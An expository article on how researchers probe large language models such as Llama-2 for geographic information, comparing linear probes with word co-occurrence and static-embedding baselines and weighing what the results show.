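# Spatial and geographic representations in large language models

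## What is claimed and how it is measured

Large language models are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. The text often mentions places and occasionally gives their coordinates, but training on text alone includes no maps. Researchers who study spatial and geographic representations ask what a model trained this way represents about where places are, and whether any of that information affects what the model writes.

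The question became prominent when Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found that a simple formula could estimate the locations of cities, lakes and buildings around the world from the internal numbers of Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. How to interpret this finding depends on the details of the measurement.

### One place name, from text to coordinates

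Fenway Park, a baseball stadium in Boston, is at about 42.35 degrees north and 71.10 degrees west. Probes use signed coordinates, with south and west negative, so its location is written as (42.35, −71.10). Fenway Park is one of roughly 30,000 US place names in Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset.

Before a model processes a name, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of "statistical relationship", which might be split into "stat", "istical" and "relationship". Similarly, "Fenway Park" might become "F", "en", "way" and "Park", though the exact split differs between models. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the names of places and historical figures through the tokenizer of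 Pythia, an open family of research models. Of these names, 97% took more than one token, and the median was three.

The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers, the token embedding, from a fixed lookup table. At this stage "Park" has the same numbers in "Fenway Park" as in "Hyde Park", so they don't identify Boston.

The embeddings then pass through a series of layers, 32 in the smallest Llama-2. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron processes each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the information passed between layers as a residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds its output to. At any depth, the total for a token is its original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. In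 models of this type, a token can receive information only from the tokens before it, so "Park" can receive information from "F", "en" and "way" and come to represent the whole name.

Researchers read the residual stream at the last token. The list of numbers there after a given layer is called the activation, and it has 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest. One can also think of the activation as a point in a space with that many dimensions. When people say two places lie close together inside a model, they mean that the points for those places are close in this space.

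A linear probe makes a prediction from an activation by multiplying each number in it by a weight and adding up the products. Two coordinates need two sets of weights, so the probe is a matrix with one column for latitude, one for longitude, and one row for each number in the activation. For example, if the activation is (2, −1, 0.5), the latitude column is (10, −15, 14) and the longitude column is (−30, 8, −6), then the predicted latitude is 20 + 15 + 7 = 42 and the predicted longitude is −60 − 8 − 3 = −71, a point about 40 km from the ballpark. A real probe does the same with thousands of numbers, and may add a constant to each coordinate.

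The weights come from places whose coordinates the researcher already has. Write the activations of *n* such places as the rows of a matrix *A*, and their true latitudes and longitudes as the rows of a two-column matrix *Y*. Gurnee and Tegmark fit the probe *W* by ridge regression:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W} \left( \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2 \right) = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y$$

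The term with *Y* sums the squared prediction errors. The term with λ penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights per coordinate could otherwise fit the noise in its training examples. To choose λ, the researchers leave out one training place at a time, predict it from the rest, and keep the value that gives the best predictions. The expression on the right is the exact solution (*I* is the identity matrix), so fitting the probe takes a single calculation. It does not change the language model.

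The probe's formula is deliberately simple because a more complex probe could compute some of the geography itself. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) warns that more complex probes may score higher but risk inferring features that the network does not use. Information is decodable if a probe can recover it from activations.

### Scoring a probe

A probe fitted on Fenway Park proves little by locating Fenway Park. Researchers therefore split their places into a training set, which fixes the weights, and a test set, which they keep for scoring. The usual score is R², computed for each coordinate:

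$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true latitude (or longitude) of place *i*, $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted one, and $\bar{y}$ is the mean. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always predicts the mean scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that scores below 0. Because the errors are squared, R² on a world map depends mostly on getting the large distances right. A probe could put every town in the correct country, jumble the towns within each country, and still score high.

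Rank correlation (usually Spearman's version) measures only order. For latitude, it compares the true south-to-north order of the places with the predicted order. The same order gives 1, no relation gives 0 and the reverse order gives −1. If a probe placed every location in the tropics but kept them in the correct order, its rank correlation would still be 1, but its R² would fall.

Errors in kilometres call for great-circle distance, the length of the shortest route between two points over the surface of a sphere. For points with latitudes φ₁ and φ₂ and longitudes θ₁ and θ₂ it is

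$$d = 2r \arcsin \sqrt{\sin^2\!\frac{\varphi_2 - \varphi_1}{2} + \cos\varphi_1 \cos\varphi_2 \sin^2\!\frac{\theta_2 - \theta_1}{2}}$$

with *r*, the radius of the Earth, at about 6,371 km. Plain degrees are a poor substitute. A degree of longitude spans about 111 km at the equator and half of that at 60 degrees north. Worse, two islands on either side of the 180th meridian can have longitudes of 179 and −179, which differ by 358 as numbers although only two degrees separate the islands. Ridge regression on longitude treats the 358 as real.

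Errors measured in kilometres can mislead. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a 500 km miss matters far more on the East Coast of the United States than in Siberia, so they also report "proximity error", the share of places that the probe puts closer to a place's true position than it puts the place itself. For Fenway Park, this is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to the real ballpark than Fenway Park's own predicted position. A score of 0 is ideal and 0.5 is chance.

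### Word statistics and the maps one can draw from them

The main rival explanation for a successful probe is based on co-occurrence statistics, which are counts of how often pairs of words appear near each other in text. For example, "Boston" appears near "Massachusetts", "Harvard" and "Red Sox" far more often than near "Nairobi".

A static word embedding compresses such statistics into one fixed vector per word, often 300 numbers long, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Word2Vec and GloVe are two widely used sets. "Cambridge" has a single static vector that blends text about the cities in England and Massachusetts, whereas a language model's activation for "Cambridge" changes with the words before it. For a name of several words, researchers can average the vectors, but this loses the word order.

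One can fit the same ridge regression to static vectors, using the same places and the same split, to see how much of the score can be achieved without a language model. A simpler predictor used for this comparison is called a control baseline.

Multidimensional scaling draws a map without any coordinates to learn from. It takes a table of distances between pairs of places, like the mileage chart in a road atlas, and looks for positions on a plane whose mutual distances match the table as closely as possible. If $d_{ij}$ is the entry for places *i* and *j*, and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are their positions on the plane, one version makes the following sum as small as it can:

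$$\sum_{i<j} \left( d_{ij} - \|x_i - x_j\| \right)^2$$

Researchers can build a map of cities from a table of distances between them, and these don't have to be measured distances. A researcher can treat two cities as close if their names often appear together, or can use the distances a language model gives when asked. The table doesn't determine the map's orientation, so the map may come out rotated or mirrored, and the researcher has to align it with the real map before comparing the two.

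### Four claims

The claim that a model "has a map" can mean at least four things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that location is decodable. Probing studies with a proper test set measure this directly, and a control baseline shows how much of the score comes from the language model. But decodability means only that an outside observer can extract the information, and Gurnee and Tegmark write that it does not imply that the model uses it.

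A stronger claim is that the activations form a map-like arrangement, in which relations among activations mirror relations among places. Philosophers call this a structural correspondence. Locations can be decodable without it, as a thought experiment from Gurnee and Tegmark shows. Suppose an activation contained only a separate on-off signal for each country, with no information about which countries are neighbours. A linear probe could still weight each signal by the coordinates of its country's centre, and so put every place at the centre of its country. The map would then be in the probe, which learned it from the coordinates in its training data. To test whether the activations themselves have a map-like arrangement, researchers compare distances between activations with distances on the globe, or they leave a whole country, state or continent out of the probe's training data and check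 where the probe puts it.

Even if the arrangement is faithful, the model might not *use* it, so use is a separate claim. Williams illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Neurons may differ slightly in colour, and someone could find a way to match their shades to things in a person's surroundings, but the shades represent nothing, since probably nothing in the brain responds to them. The natural test for use is to intervene by changing an activation while the model runs and checking whether the output changes to match. For instance, a researcher might push the activation for "Fenway Park" in the direction that the probe associates with west. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed use in this sense as one of three criteria for representation. Williams also requires that the model's success at its task depend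 on how well the internal pattern matches the world.

Finally, some claims concern whether the model's answers about places are accurate and consistent with one another. Studies test these claims by questioning the model, without examining its internals. *GPSBench* (2026), for example, tests whether models can connect GPS coordinates with places, and adds random noise to the coordinates to check whether the answers depend on memorised strings of digits. Answers can be consistent without being accurate. If a model doubled every distance, its distances would all be wrong but would still describe a possible layout. If it put A 100 km from B, B 100 km from C, and A 300 km from C, its answers would be inconsistent, because no set of positions could satisfy all three. Metric consistency means passing such checks on distances and directions.

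A model could answer geographic questions correctly without an internal map, for instance by memorising that Boston is about 300 km from New York without representing where either city is. It could also have a map and still answer badly. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) make this second point in *World Modeling in Transformers* about a model trained on routes through Manhattan. The model's impossible turns may come from an incoherent street map, or from a coherent map and a faulty mechanism for locating the taxi on it.

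### Map or traces

Researchers disagree about why coordinates can be decoded from a model's activations. On one view, knowing where places are helps a model predict text about them, so training produces something like a map inside the model. On the other, the decoding works because neighbouring places share languages, weather and institutions, which are reflected in the text. A model that learns which words occur together will then give neighbouring places similar activations without representing their positions. Barenholtz, who argues for the word-association view, says that decoding accuracy is compatible with both views and does not claim to have shown that models lack a map. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) still draws the same contrast between co-occurrence and a continuous spatial field inside the model.

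Williams adds that interventions may not settle whether a model relies on a match between its activations and the world. Word statistics partly mirror the world, so the model might instead exploit a match between its activations and those statistics, and the match with the world would be a by-product. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had written about it yet. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland, but its answer would fit what people write. Whether that counts as a failure depends on which task one takes the model to be performing. Barenholtz proposes looking for similar cases in geography, where a place's described location differs from the one its name and neighbours would suggest.

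## Geography in word co-occurrence and word embeddings before large language models

Cognitive scientists were drawing maps from word counts more than a decade before anyone probed Llama-2. They wanted to know how much people could learn about the positions of cities just by reading about other things. Their results matter for language models because a large model isn't needed to explain geography that simple word counts can recover.

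### Why writers mention nearby places together

Writers tend to mention nearby places together, so text can reflect which places are close even when it doesn't state where they are. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, give the example of Copenhagen and Malmö, which are in different countries but are connected by a bridge, so people write about "the bridge between Copenhagen and Malmö". They add that towns in one municipality tend to appear alongside its name, and that a natural disaster or a development project can bring several neighbouring towns into the same reports. Recchia and Louwerse (2014), in *Grounding the Ungrounded*, connect this pattern with what geographers call Tobler's first law, that near things are more related than distant things.

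Two cities can also appear near similar words without ever appearing together. For example, reports on Memphis and reports on Nashville both mention Tennessee, but the two cities may never share a paragraph in a small collection of text. Such indirect links are called higher-order co-occurrences, and they are useful because direct co-occurrences are scarce.

### A map from invented counts

Suppose a collection of news reports mentions Seattle, San Diego and Miami 1,000 times each and Boston 2,000 times, and someone counts the sentences that name two of these cities. All counts in this example are invented.

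| Pair | Sentences naming both | Adjusted for Boston's frequency | Distance (60 ÷ adjusted count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle – San Diego | 20 | 20 | 3 |
| Boston – Miami | 40 | 20 | 3 |
| San Diego – Miami | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Seattle – Boston | 30 | 15 | 4 |
| Seattle – Miami | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| San Diego – Boston | 24 | 12 | 5 |

The raw counts are misleading. Seattle appears with Boston more often than with San Diego, but only because Boston appears more often with everything. Dividing each count by the product of the two cities' frequencies corrects for this, which here amounts to halving every count that involves Boston. Recchia and Louwerse use the logarithm of the same ratio, known as pointwise mutual information:

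$$I(x,y) = \log_2 \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

*P(x)* and *P(y)* are the number of times each name occurs, divided by the total number of words in the collection, and *P(x,y)* is the number of times the two names occur together, divided by the same total.

The next step is to convert the counts into distances, so that pairs with high counts end up close together. Many rules would do this, and each distance in the table is simply 60 divided by the adjusted count.

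If San Diego is at (0, 0) and Seattle is at (0, 3), Miami must be at (4, 0) or (−4, 0). It is 4 units from San Diego and 5 from Seattle, and since 3² + 4² = 5², the three cities form a right triangle with the right angle at San Diego. If we place Miami at (4, 0), Boston can only be at (4, 3), since it is 4 units from Seattle, 5 from San Diego and 3 from Miami.

The result is a rectangle with the four cities at the correct corners. It is too tall, since the real north–south sides are about half as long as the east–west ones. The choice of (4, 0) for Miami was arbitrary, because the counts do not determine which way is north or east. Choosing (−4, 0) would fit the distances equally well but put Miami and Boston on the Pacific.

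Real counts don't fit this neatly, so researchers use multidimensional scaling to find the positions that fit best. They also need a way to handle pairs that never occur together, because the rule above would divide by zero for them.

### Newspapers, novels and other languages

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, dealt with the missing pairs by using latent semantic analysis, which uses higher-order co-occurrences. They took 50 large US cities and samples of the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* from 1994 to 1996, with three to five million words from each paper. For each paper they built a table with a row for every word and a column for every paragraph. The *New York Times* table had 53,263 rows and 35,299 columns. They then used singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, to compress each row to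 300 numbers, so that words from similar contexts had similar rows. They measured the similarity between two cities by the cosine of the angle between their rows, converted the similarities into distances, and used the distances to make a two-dimensional map.

They scored each map with bidimensional regression, which aligns one map with another as closely as possible and reports the correlation *r* between the aligned positions. The scores were .53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, .43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and .28 for the *New York Times*, so the best map accounted for 28% of the variation (*r*²) and the worst for about 8%. Even a meaningless map scores above zero after alignment. In *The Chinese Route Argument*, Louwerse, Hutchinson and Cai (2012) ran simulations to find the chance level for 48 cities and got an average of .13. The *New York Times* result is therefore above chance, but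 not by much.

Some of the noise came from the names themselves. The method gave "New York" and "New Orleans" a similarity of .88, presumably because both contain "new". It also could not distinguish Washington the city from Washington the state.

Newspaper stories often open with a dateline that names a city and its state, so the method might have learned little more than which cities share a state. Louwerse and Zwaan raised this concern themselves and repeated the test with direct co-occurrences in a trillion words of web text, counting only cities that appeared within four or five words of each other. The map still scored .32. Louwerse, Hutchinson and Cai later obtained .57 for 48 Chinese cities from a collection of Chinese books, where datelines matter little, and .53 for 50 Middle Eastern cities from Arabic books and news.

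For comparison, Louwerse and Zwaan asked 28 students in Memphis to mark the same 50 US cities on a blank grid. The students' average positions correlated with the true longitudes at .81 and the true latitudes at .83, far higher than for any of the newspapers. On the bidimensional score the students reached only .56, which was not significantly different from the newspapers, so how close the word counts came to human knowledge depends on the measure. Population was easier to recover from the newspapers than location. The number of times a newspaper named a city correlated with the city's population at .61 to .85, and for two of the three newspapers this was significantly better than the students' estimates.

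Recchia and Louwerse repeated the newspaper study and improved the maps, reaching an average correlation of .66 after leaving out short documents. This was the best result from many settings, all scored on the same 50 cities, so it probably overstates the method's accuracy a little. They made a much larger gain by using the known coordinates of 1,283 other US towns. For each of the 50 cities, they found the towns with the highest pointwise mutual information with that city, discarded those that lay far from the rest, and averaged the positions of the remainder to estimate the city's location. The correlation rose to between .78 and .91, depending on how many towns they used. Like a linear probe, this method starts from places with known coordinates, but it doesn't use a neural network.

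Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, applied the approach to *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings*, and found that co-occurrences of city names predicted the cities' longitude and latitude in Middle-earth. They also asked people to estimate the cities' positions after either reading the texts or memorising a map. The two groups gave similar answers, but the word statistics predicted the readers' estimates better than the map group's. Because Middle-earth is fictional, the pattern can't come from news coverage or other writing about real places. A likely source is the plot, in which characters travel from one place to the next and the narration follows them.

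The texts in all of these studies contain explicit statements about location and also tend to mention neighbours together. Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020), in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, separated these two sources of information. They invented maps of 20 cities and wrote a sentence for every ordered pair, such as "A is north of B" or, in another version, "A is near to B". From these they assembled collections of 10,000 sentences, some with every pair equally common and others with nearby pairs more common. They tried four standard methods, including latent semantic analysis, GloVe and a version of Word2Vec. Only 2 of 24 reconstructed maps matched the original significantly when all pairs were equally common, compared with 23 of 24 when nearby pairs were more common, with correlations from .67 to 1.00 for those 23.

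These methods therefore treated "A is north of B" mostly as another sentence containing both A and B. A fifth method, which stores every sentence and compares contexts only when queried, recovered the maps even from the evenly sampled text, so the text did contain the information. A language model also uses word order and the words between the names. It could in principle learn from explicit statements as well as from frequencies, so a good map inside one need not come from co-occurrence alone.

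### Predicting coordinates from word vectors

Maps drawn from text in this way give only relative positions, as *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) points out, whereas regression gives latitudes and longitudes.

Gupta and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Vectors Encode Referential Attributes*, used regression to predict attributes of countries and cities from Word2Vec vectors. Konkol and colleagues (2017) studied coordinates in *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*. Together, as Barenholtz summarises, the two studies showed that Word2Vec vectors predict coordinates, population and GDP. Neither study compared static vectors with the newer models that compute a new vector for a word in each context.

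Liétard and colleagues made that comparison in 2021, using 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants and 249 countries and territories. They defined the position of each country or territory as the centre of its area. They compared Word2Vec with five models released in 2018 and 2019: BERT and RoBERTa, each in a base and a large version, and GPT-2. BERT and RoBERTa learn by filling in hidden words and can use the text on both sides, while GPT-2 predicts the next word from the text before it.

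They put each name into three simple sentences, such as "He lives in X", and averaged the model's last four layers. If a name had several tokens, they averaged over those too. This may have handicapped GPT-2, because its representation of "Los" in "Los Angeles" can't include information from "Angeles".

They trained a linear probe and a small neural network with 100 hidden units on these vectors, using 80% of the cities for training and the rest for testing. There were too few countries for a single split, so they used five-fold cross-validation for those instead. As a control, they shuffled the coordinates among the places and retrained the probes, repeating this ten times. The table gives the average errors in kilometres, and the last column gives the accuracy on a separate task about borders.

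| Model | Cities, linear | Cities, network | Countries, linear | Countries, network | Borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 3,447 | 2,612 | 4,379 | 3,738 | 85% |
| BERT | 3,780 | 4,195 | 4,944 | 4,950 | 86% |
| BERT-large | 3,077 | 3,315 | 4,488 | 3,603 | 87% |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 | 4,613 | 5,658 | 5,111 | 81% |
| RoBERTa | 4,148 | 4,278 | 5,036 | 5,522 | 82% |
| RoBERTa-large | 3,686 | 3,876 | 4,433 | 4,764 | 84% |

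With shuffled coordinates, the errors for cities were around 7,000 km for the linear probe and 8,000 km for the network, so every model contained some geographic information, but none contained much. For scale, Seattle and Boston are about 4,000 km apart. Liétard and colleagues describe the predictions as relatively accurate by continent but not precise.

In the study by Liétard and colleagues, Word2Vec had the lowest error in two of the four comparisons and BERT-large in the other two, including the linear probe on cities. Barenholtz therefore slightly overstates the result in citing the study as finding the newer models no better than Word2Vec at predicting city coordinates. Liétard and colleagues also report the proportion by which each probe reduces the error of its shuffled control. For the linear city probe, this is 1 − 3,077/6,911, or .55, for BERT-large and .50 for Word2Vec. On this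 measure, Word2Vec leads in only one of the four comparisons. It was still a strong baseline and beat GPT-2 in all four comparisons. However, its vectors were trained on at least 100 billion words of Google News, while BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

In the border task, a classifier used two countries' vectors to predict whether the countries share a border. Every model scored above 80%, compared with about 50% for the shuffled control. Liétard and colleagues warn that tests of local relations are too easy, because models that misplace countries by thousands of kilometres can pass them. A classifier could get many pairs right just by recognising that countries such as Peru and Mongolia are in different parts of the world.

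Results for population were less consistent. For cities, the network reduced the squared error by 62% to 71% with the newer models and by 51% with Word2Vec. With the linear probe, Word2Vec did best at 63%, while the others ranged from 40% to 55%. For countries, the linear probe on Word2Vec did worse than its shuffled control. Squared errors on country populations depend heavily on China and India, so scores from a set of 249 may not be very stable.

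Finally, they compared the vectors directly, without a probe. In every model, the vectors for two cities in the same country were on average more similar than those for two cities in different countries. The gap was wide in Word2Vec, with average cosines of .51 and .24. It was tiny in GPT-2, at .90 and .89, because nearly all of its vectors point in similar directions. GPT-2's vectors may still contain information about countries, since a probe can pick out small differences that barely affect an overall similarity score.

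### Few cities, small models, weak correlations

Gurnee and Tegmark briefly addressed this literature when presenting their own results. They wrote that the earlier studies covered "a few hundred well known cities" and found fairly weak correlations. Liétard and colleagues had called the geographic knowledge in language models limited, which Gurnee and Tegmark thought was probably because the largest model tested had 345 million parameters. They described that model as 500 times smaller than the largest Llama-2, but the largest Llama-2 has 70 billion parameters, which makes it about 200 times larger.

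In the 2021 data, the large version of BERT or RoBERTa had a smaller error than the base version in all eight comparisons on coordinates.

The complaint about famous cities is a fair criticism of the map-drawing studies, which used about 50 cities each. In Louwerse and Zwaan's *New York Times* sample, the correlation was .59 for the seven most frequently mentioned cities and .24 for the 33 least mentioned, which suggests it would have been even lower for obscure towns. But the groups are small, and in the *Los Angeles Times* the correlation was highest for the middle group. The complaint doesn't apply to the 2021 study by Liétard and colleagues, which used 3,527 cities. Barenholtz says Gurnee and Tegmark criticized that study for covering only a few hundred cities, but their remark was about the other work.

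The weak correlations are partly due to a harder task. Louwerse and Zwaan's method received no coordinates until the final alignment, whereas a probe learns from thousands of them. Once Recchia and Louwerse supplied known positions, word counts alone reached .91. Those cities were all in the United States, so the result can't come from sorting places by country. Word statistics can evidently place big American cities in roughly the right arrangement, and the Chinese result, though weaker, points the same way.

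A probe that identifies continents correctly, or places famous American cities in roughly the right order on a map, is therefore not by itself evidence that a model has learned anything beyond word statistics. Researchers have since explained mathematically why such statistics produce map-like arrangements. The older studies don't show how well the same statistics would locate tens of thousands of less famous places. Gurnee and Tegmark didn't test static embeddings on their dataset, but Barenholtz later did, and found that they recover a good part of what Llama-2 does.

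## The Llama-2 probing study of 2023

Research on board games inspired Gurnee and Tegmark's study. Other researchers had trained small models on sequences of Othello moves and found that a linear formula could recover the state of the board from the activations. Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether ordinary language models contain similar information about the real world, and tried to extract a map. They built three datasets of places and three of dates, such as the release dates of songs and films. They then ran every name through Llama-2 and fitted linear probes to the last-token activations, as in the Fenway Park example.

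### Three sets of places

The world dataset has 39,585 names, including "Los Angeles", "Caspian Sea" and "St. Peter's Basilica". They come from DBpedia, a database of facts from Wikipedia. Gurnee and Tegmark collected populated places, natural features and structures, matched each one to its Wikipedia article, and dropped any whose article had fewer than 5,000 views from 2018 to 2020. They used page views as a rough guide to whether a language model would have learned about a place. They write that the data still includes many places the models haven't learned about, which contaminates the activations.

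The articles all come from English Wikipedia, so the set leans towards English-speaking countries. It also includes many more railway stations from the United Kingdom than from any other country, so the word "station" suggests that a place is British even if that particular station does not appear in the model's training data.

About a quarter of the names ended with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed these to the form "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not read the activation for "Iowa" itself. This only partly solves the problem, because the input still includes the state or province, and "County" can receive information from "Iowa" through attention.

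The United States set has 29,997 names. It combines the American structures and natural features from the world set with colleges, counties, cities and zip codes. It covers only the 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C., and leaves out cities with fewer than 500 people. Because some names repeat (the country has 31 Washington Counties), Gurnee and Tegmark removed duplicates unless one place had at least twice the population of the next largest with the same name. The zip codes are an odd inclusion because their first digit runs from 0 in the Northeast to 9 on the West Coast, so a model could get a rough longitude from the digits.

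For New York City, Gurnee and Tegmark used the city government's list of points of interest, which includes schools, places of worship, bridges and public housing. They removed many buoys, leaving 19,838 names. Some sites, such as LaGuardia airport, have many entries, so they put all of a site's entries in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, a probe could locate one airport building by having learned the position of another.

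### How accurate the probes were

The table shows R² on test places for the largest Llama-2. The last column is for a small neural network that Gurnee and Tegmark trained as a more flexible alternative to the linear probe.

| Places | Linear probe | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| World | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| United States | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 |

These scores come from a layer 60% of the way through the model. Earlier layers and smaller models did worse, and adding a request for the coordinates before the place name in the prompt made little difference.

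Errors can still be large at the world set's R² of 0.911. The root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error, is √(1 − R²) times the standard deviation of the true values, or 0.30 standard deviations here. If the longitudes had a standard deviation of 70 degrees, for example, the typical error would be about 21 degrees, or 2,300 km at the equator.

The typical error for the United States was 0.37 standard deviations, but the distances are much smaller. For New York it was 0.80, only about 20% less than if the probe had put every place at the average location. Gurnee and Tegmark expected New York to be the hardest because most of its entries are obscure. The largest model's advantage over the smaller models was greatest for New York, and they suggest that sufficiently large models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities.

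### Is the encoding linear?

Most earlier evidence that models encode features linearly concerned yes-or-no features, whereas latitude and longitude vary continuously. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore compared the linear probe with a network that can also fit curved relationships:

$$\hat{y} = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

Here *x* is the activation, *W*₁ and *W*₂ are weight matrices, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network has 256 hidden units and, for the largest Llama-2, about 2.1 million weights, compared with 16,384 for the linear probe.

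The network's extra flexibility hardly helped. Across the three sizes of Llama-2 and the three sets of places, it never raised R² by more than 0.020 over the linear probe. On New York, the network did worse than the linear probe at all three model sizes, probably because it could fit more of the noise.

This test could have detected a model that stored longitude as a position on a circle, with islands on either side of the 180th meridian next to each other. A linear probe would have to estimate the angle from its sine and cosine. For longitudes spread evenly around the globe, its best possible R² would be 6/π², or about 0.61, while a network could get much closer to 1. The difference would be smaller in practice because real places leave a wide gap in the Pacific, but a circular encoding should still give the network a clear advantage, and in the world results its advantage is only slight.

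Gurnee and Tegmark call this strong evidence that space is represented linearly, "or at the very least" that it is linearly decodable. The test supports only the weaker claim, because a linear formula can recover latitude even when the representations lie on a surface that curves through many dimensions.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, found evidence of such a surface. Modell reused 17,381 of the US places and took activations from layer 16 of the smallest Llama-2, halfway through the model. An ordinary probe finds the weights that best predict a fixed target, such as latitude, while Modell's method also searches for the target. It finds the smooth function of location that a linear formula can predict most accurately from the activations, then the next best function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

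Modell found many functions this way. If the model stored location on a flat plane, there would be only two, each a weighted sum of latitude and longitude. The best function was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude. By recombining the top 32, Modell obtained functions that each picked out a small area, in many cases a single state. A linear formula couldn't pick out states from a flat two-dimensional map, because whether a place is in a particular state is not a weighted sum of its latitude and longitude.

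Latitude and longitude are therefore two of many spatial properties that a probe can read from these activations. A probe could find them even if the model didn't use them as its axes.

### Leaving out whole countries

Gurnee and Tegmark worried that the model might contain only a separate signal for each country, and that the probe had learned where each country was from its own training data. They expected such signals to exist but wanted to know whether they explained the whole result. To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data and checked where the probe put it.

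If the model's activations contained only a signal for each country, a probe trained without French places would put all French places at about the same point, near the average position of the places in its training data. The France signal would be off for every place in that data, so ridge regression would give it a weight of zero.

Gurnee and Tegmark did the same with US states and New York's boroughs. The table gives the average proximity error for the largest Llama-2, where 0.5 is chance.

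| Places | Block | Error with block in training | Error with block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |

Leaving a country out of the probe's training data more than doubled the error, measured as the share of places that the probe put closer to a target's true location than it put the target itself. Leaving out a state raised the error by less, and leaving out a borough brought it close to chance.

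Gurnee and Tegmark also plotted the predictions for the countries they had left out. The probe tended to put these countries in the right direction relative to the others, but in the wrong absolute position. This counts against the simplest version of the country-signal explanation, under which the probe would not be expected to shift a missing country in any particular direction. They took the result as "weak evidence" that the probe reads features the model has learned, but memorises how to convert the model's coordinates into human ones.

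But a slightly richer set of signals could produce the same pattern. If the activations for French towns also contain a signal for Europe, the probe would learn from Germany, Spain and other countries to associate that signal with the middle of Europe. It would then put the French towns there, which is roughly the right direction from the centre of the data but the wrong place. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a hierarchy of membership features that don't follow country borders could explain their results.

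The proximity errors don't settle the question either. If a quarter of all the places were in Europe and the probe put every French town in the middle of the continent, few places outside Europe would be closer to a French town's true position than that. The error would probably stay below about 0.25, even though the probe hadn't located France within Europe. The measured error of 0.164 is well below chance, but placing towns on the right continent might be enough to achieve it. Showing that the probe does more would require checking whether the towns inside a missing country keep their positions relative to each other, which the country's average error doesn't reveal.

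### From cities to lakes and buildings

The model might also encode the latitude of a city differently from the latitude of a lake. A probe trained on both could add up two unrelated signals and make them look like a single map. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one type of place at a time out of the probe's training data.

For the largest Llama-2, leaving a type of place out of the probe's training data raised the average proximity error on that type from 0.113 to 0.147 in the world set, from 0.173 to 0.203 in the United States set, and from 0.266 to 0.322 in the New York set. The baseline of 0.113 differs from the 0.071 in the country test partly because the study never left out a type that made up most of the training data. In the world set, populated places always stayed in, so the test shows that a probe trained largely on populated places can locate other kinds of place, but not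 that a probe trained on other kinds can locate populated places.

The errors rose only modestly, which suggests that the probe relies on much the same signals for different types of place. Those signals could still be about membership in a larger area, such as a country. Milan and Lake Como are both in Italy, so a signal for Italy would help a probe locate either of them.

### Principal components

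Even a linear probe has a lot of room to memorise. For the largest Llama-2, it has 8,192 weights per coordinate, fitted on fewer than 40,000 places. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore repeated the experiment with far fewer weights, first using principal component analysis to reduce the number of dimensions in the activations. This method finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on, without using the places' coordinates. With ten components, each place has ten numbers, and the probe needs only ten weights each for latitude and longitude.

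As Gurnee and Tegmark added components, the rank correlation rose much faster than R². The probe therefore needed fewer components to put places in roughly the right order, from south to north and from west to east, than to predict their positions in degrees. They interpret this gap, like the result for the missing countries, as a sign that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe must learn to convert. They add that location must be prominent in the activations, since it accounts for enough variation to appear in the top dozen components. A probe needs more than a few components because the first several mainly separated different types of place.

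But every activation in this test came from the name of a place, so there was little other variation to obscure location. Place names also differ by language, country and continent. A component that separated American names from Asian ones would put many longitudes in the right order while carrying little information about exact positions. One would therefore expect a gap between rank correlation and R² from coarse regional signals as well as from a map in unfamiliar coordinates.

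### The mesh conjecture

Gurnee and Tegmark ended with a guess that the model organizes places in what they call a discretized hierarchical mesh. The model would have anchor points at several levels of detail, perhaps continents, countries and cities, and each anchor would have its own direction in activation space. The model would represent each place as a weighted mixture of the nearest anchors at each level.

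Suppose Boston, at (42.36, −71.06), and Albany, at (42.65, −73.75), are anchors. The model could represent Worcester, which lies between them, as 0.7 of Boston plus 0.3 of Albany. A linear probe that had learned the two anchors' coordinates would then put Worcester at (42.45, −71.87), about 20 km from its true position.

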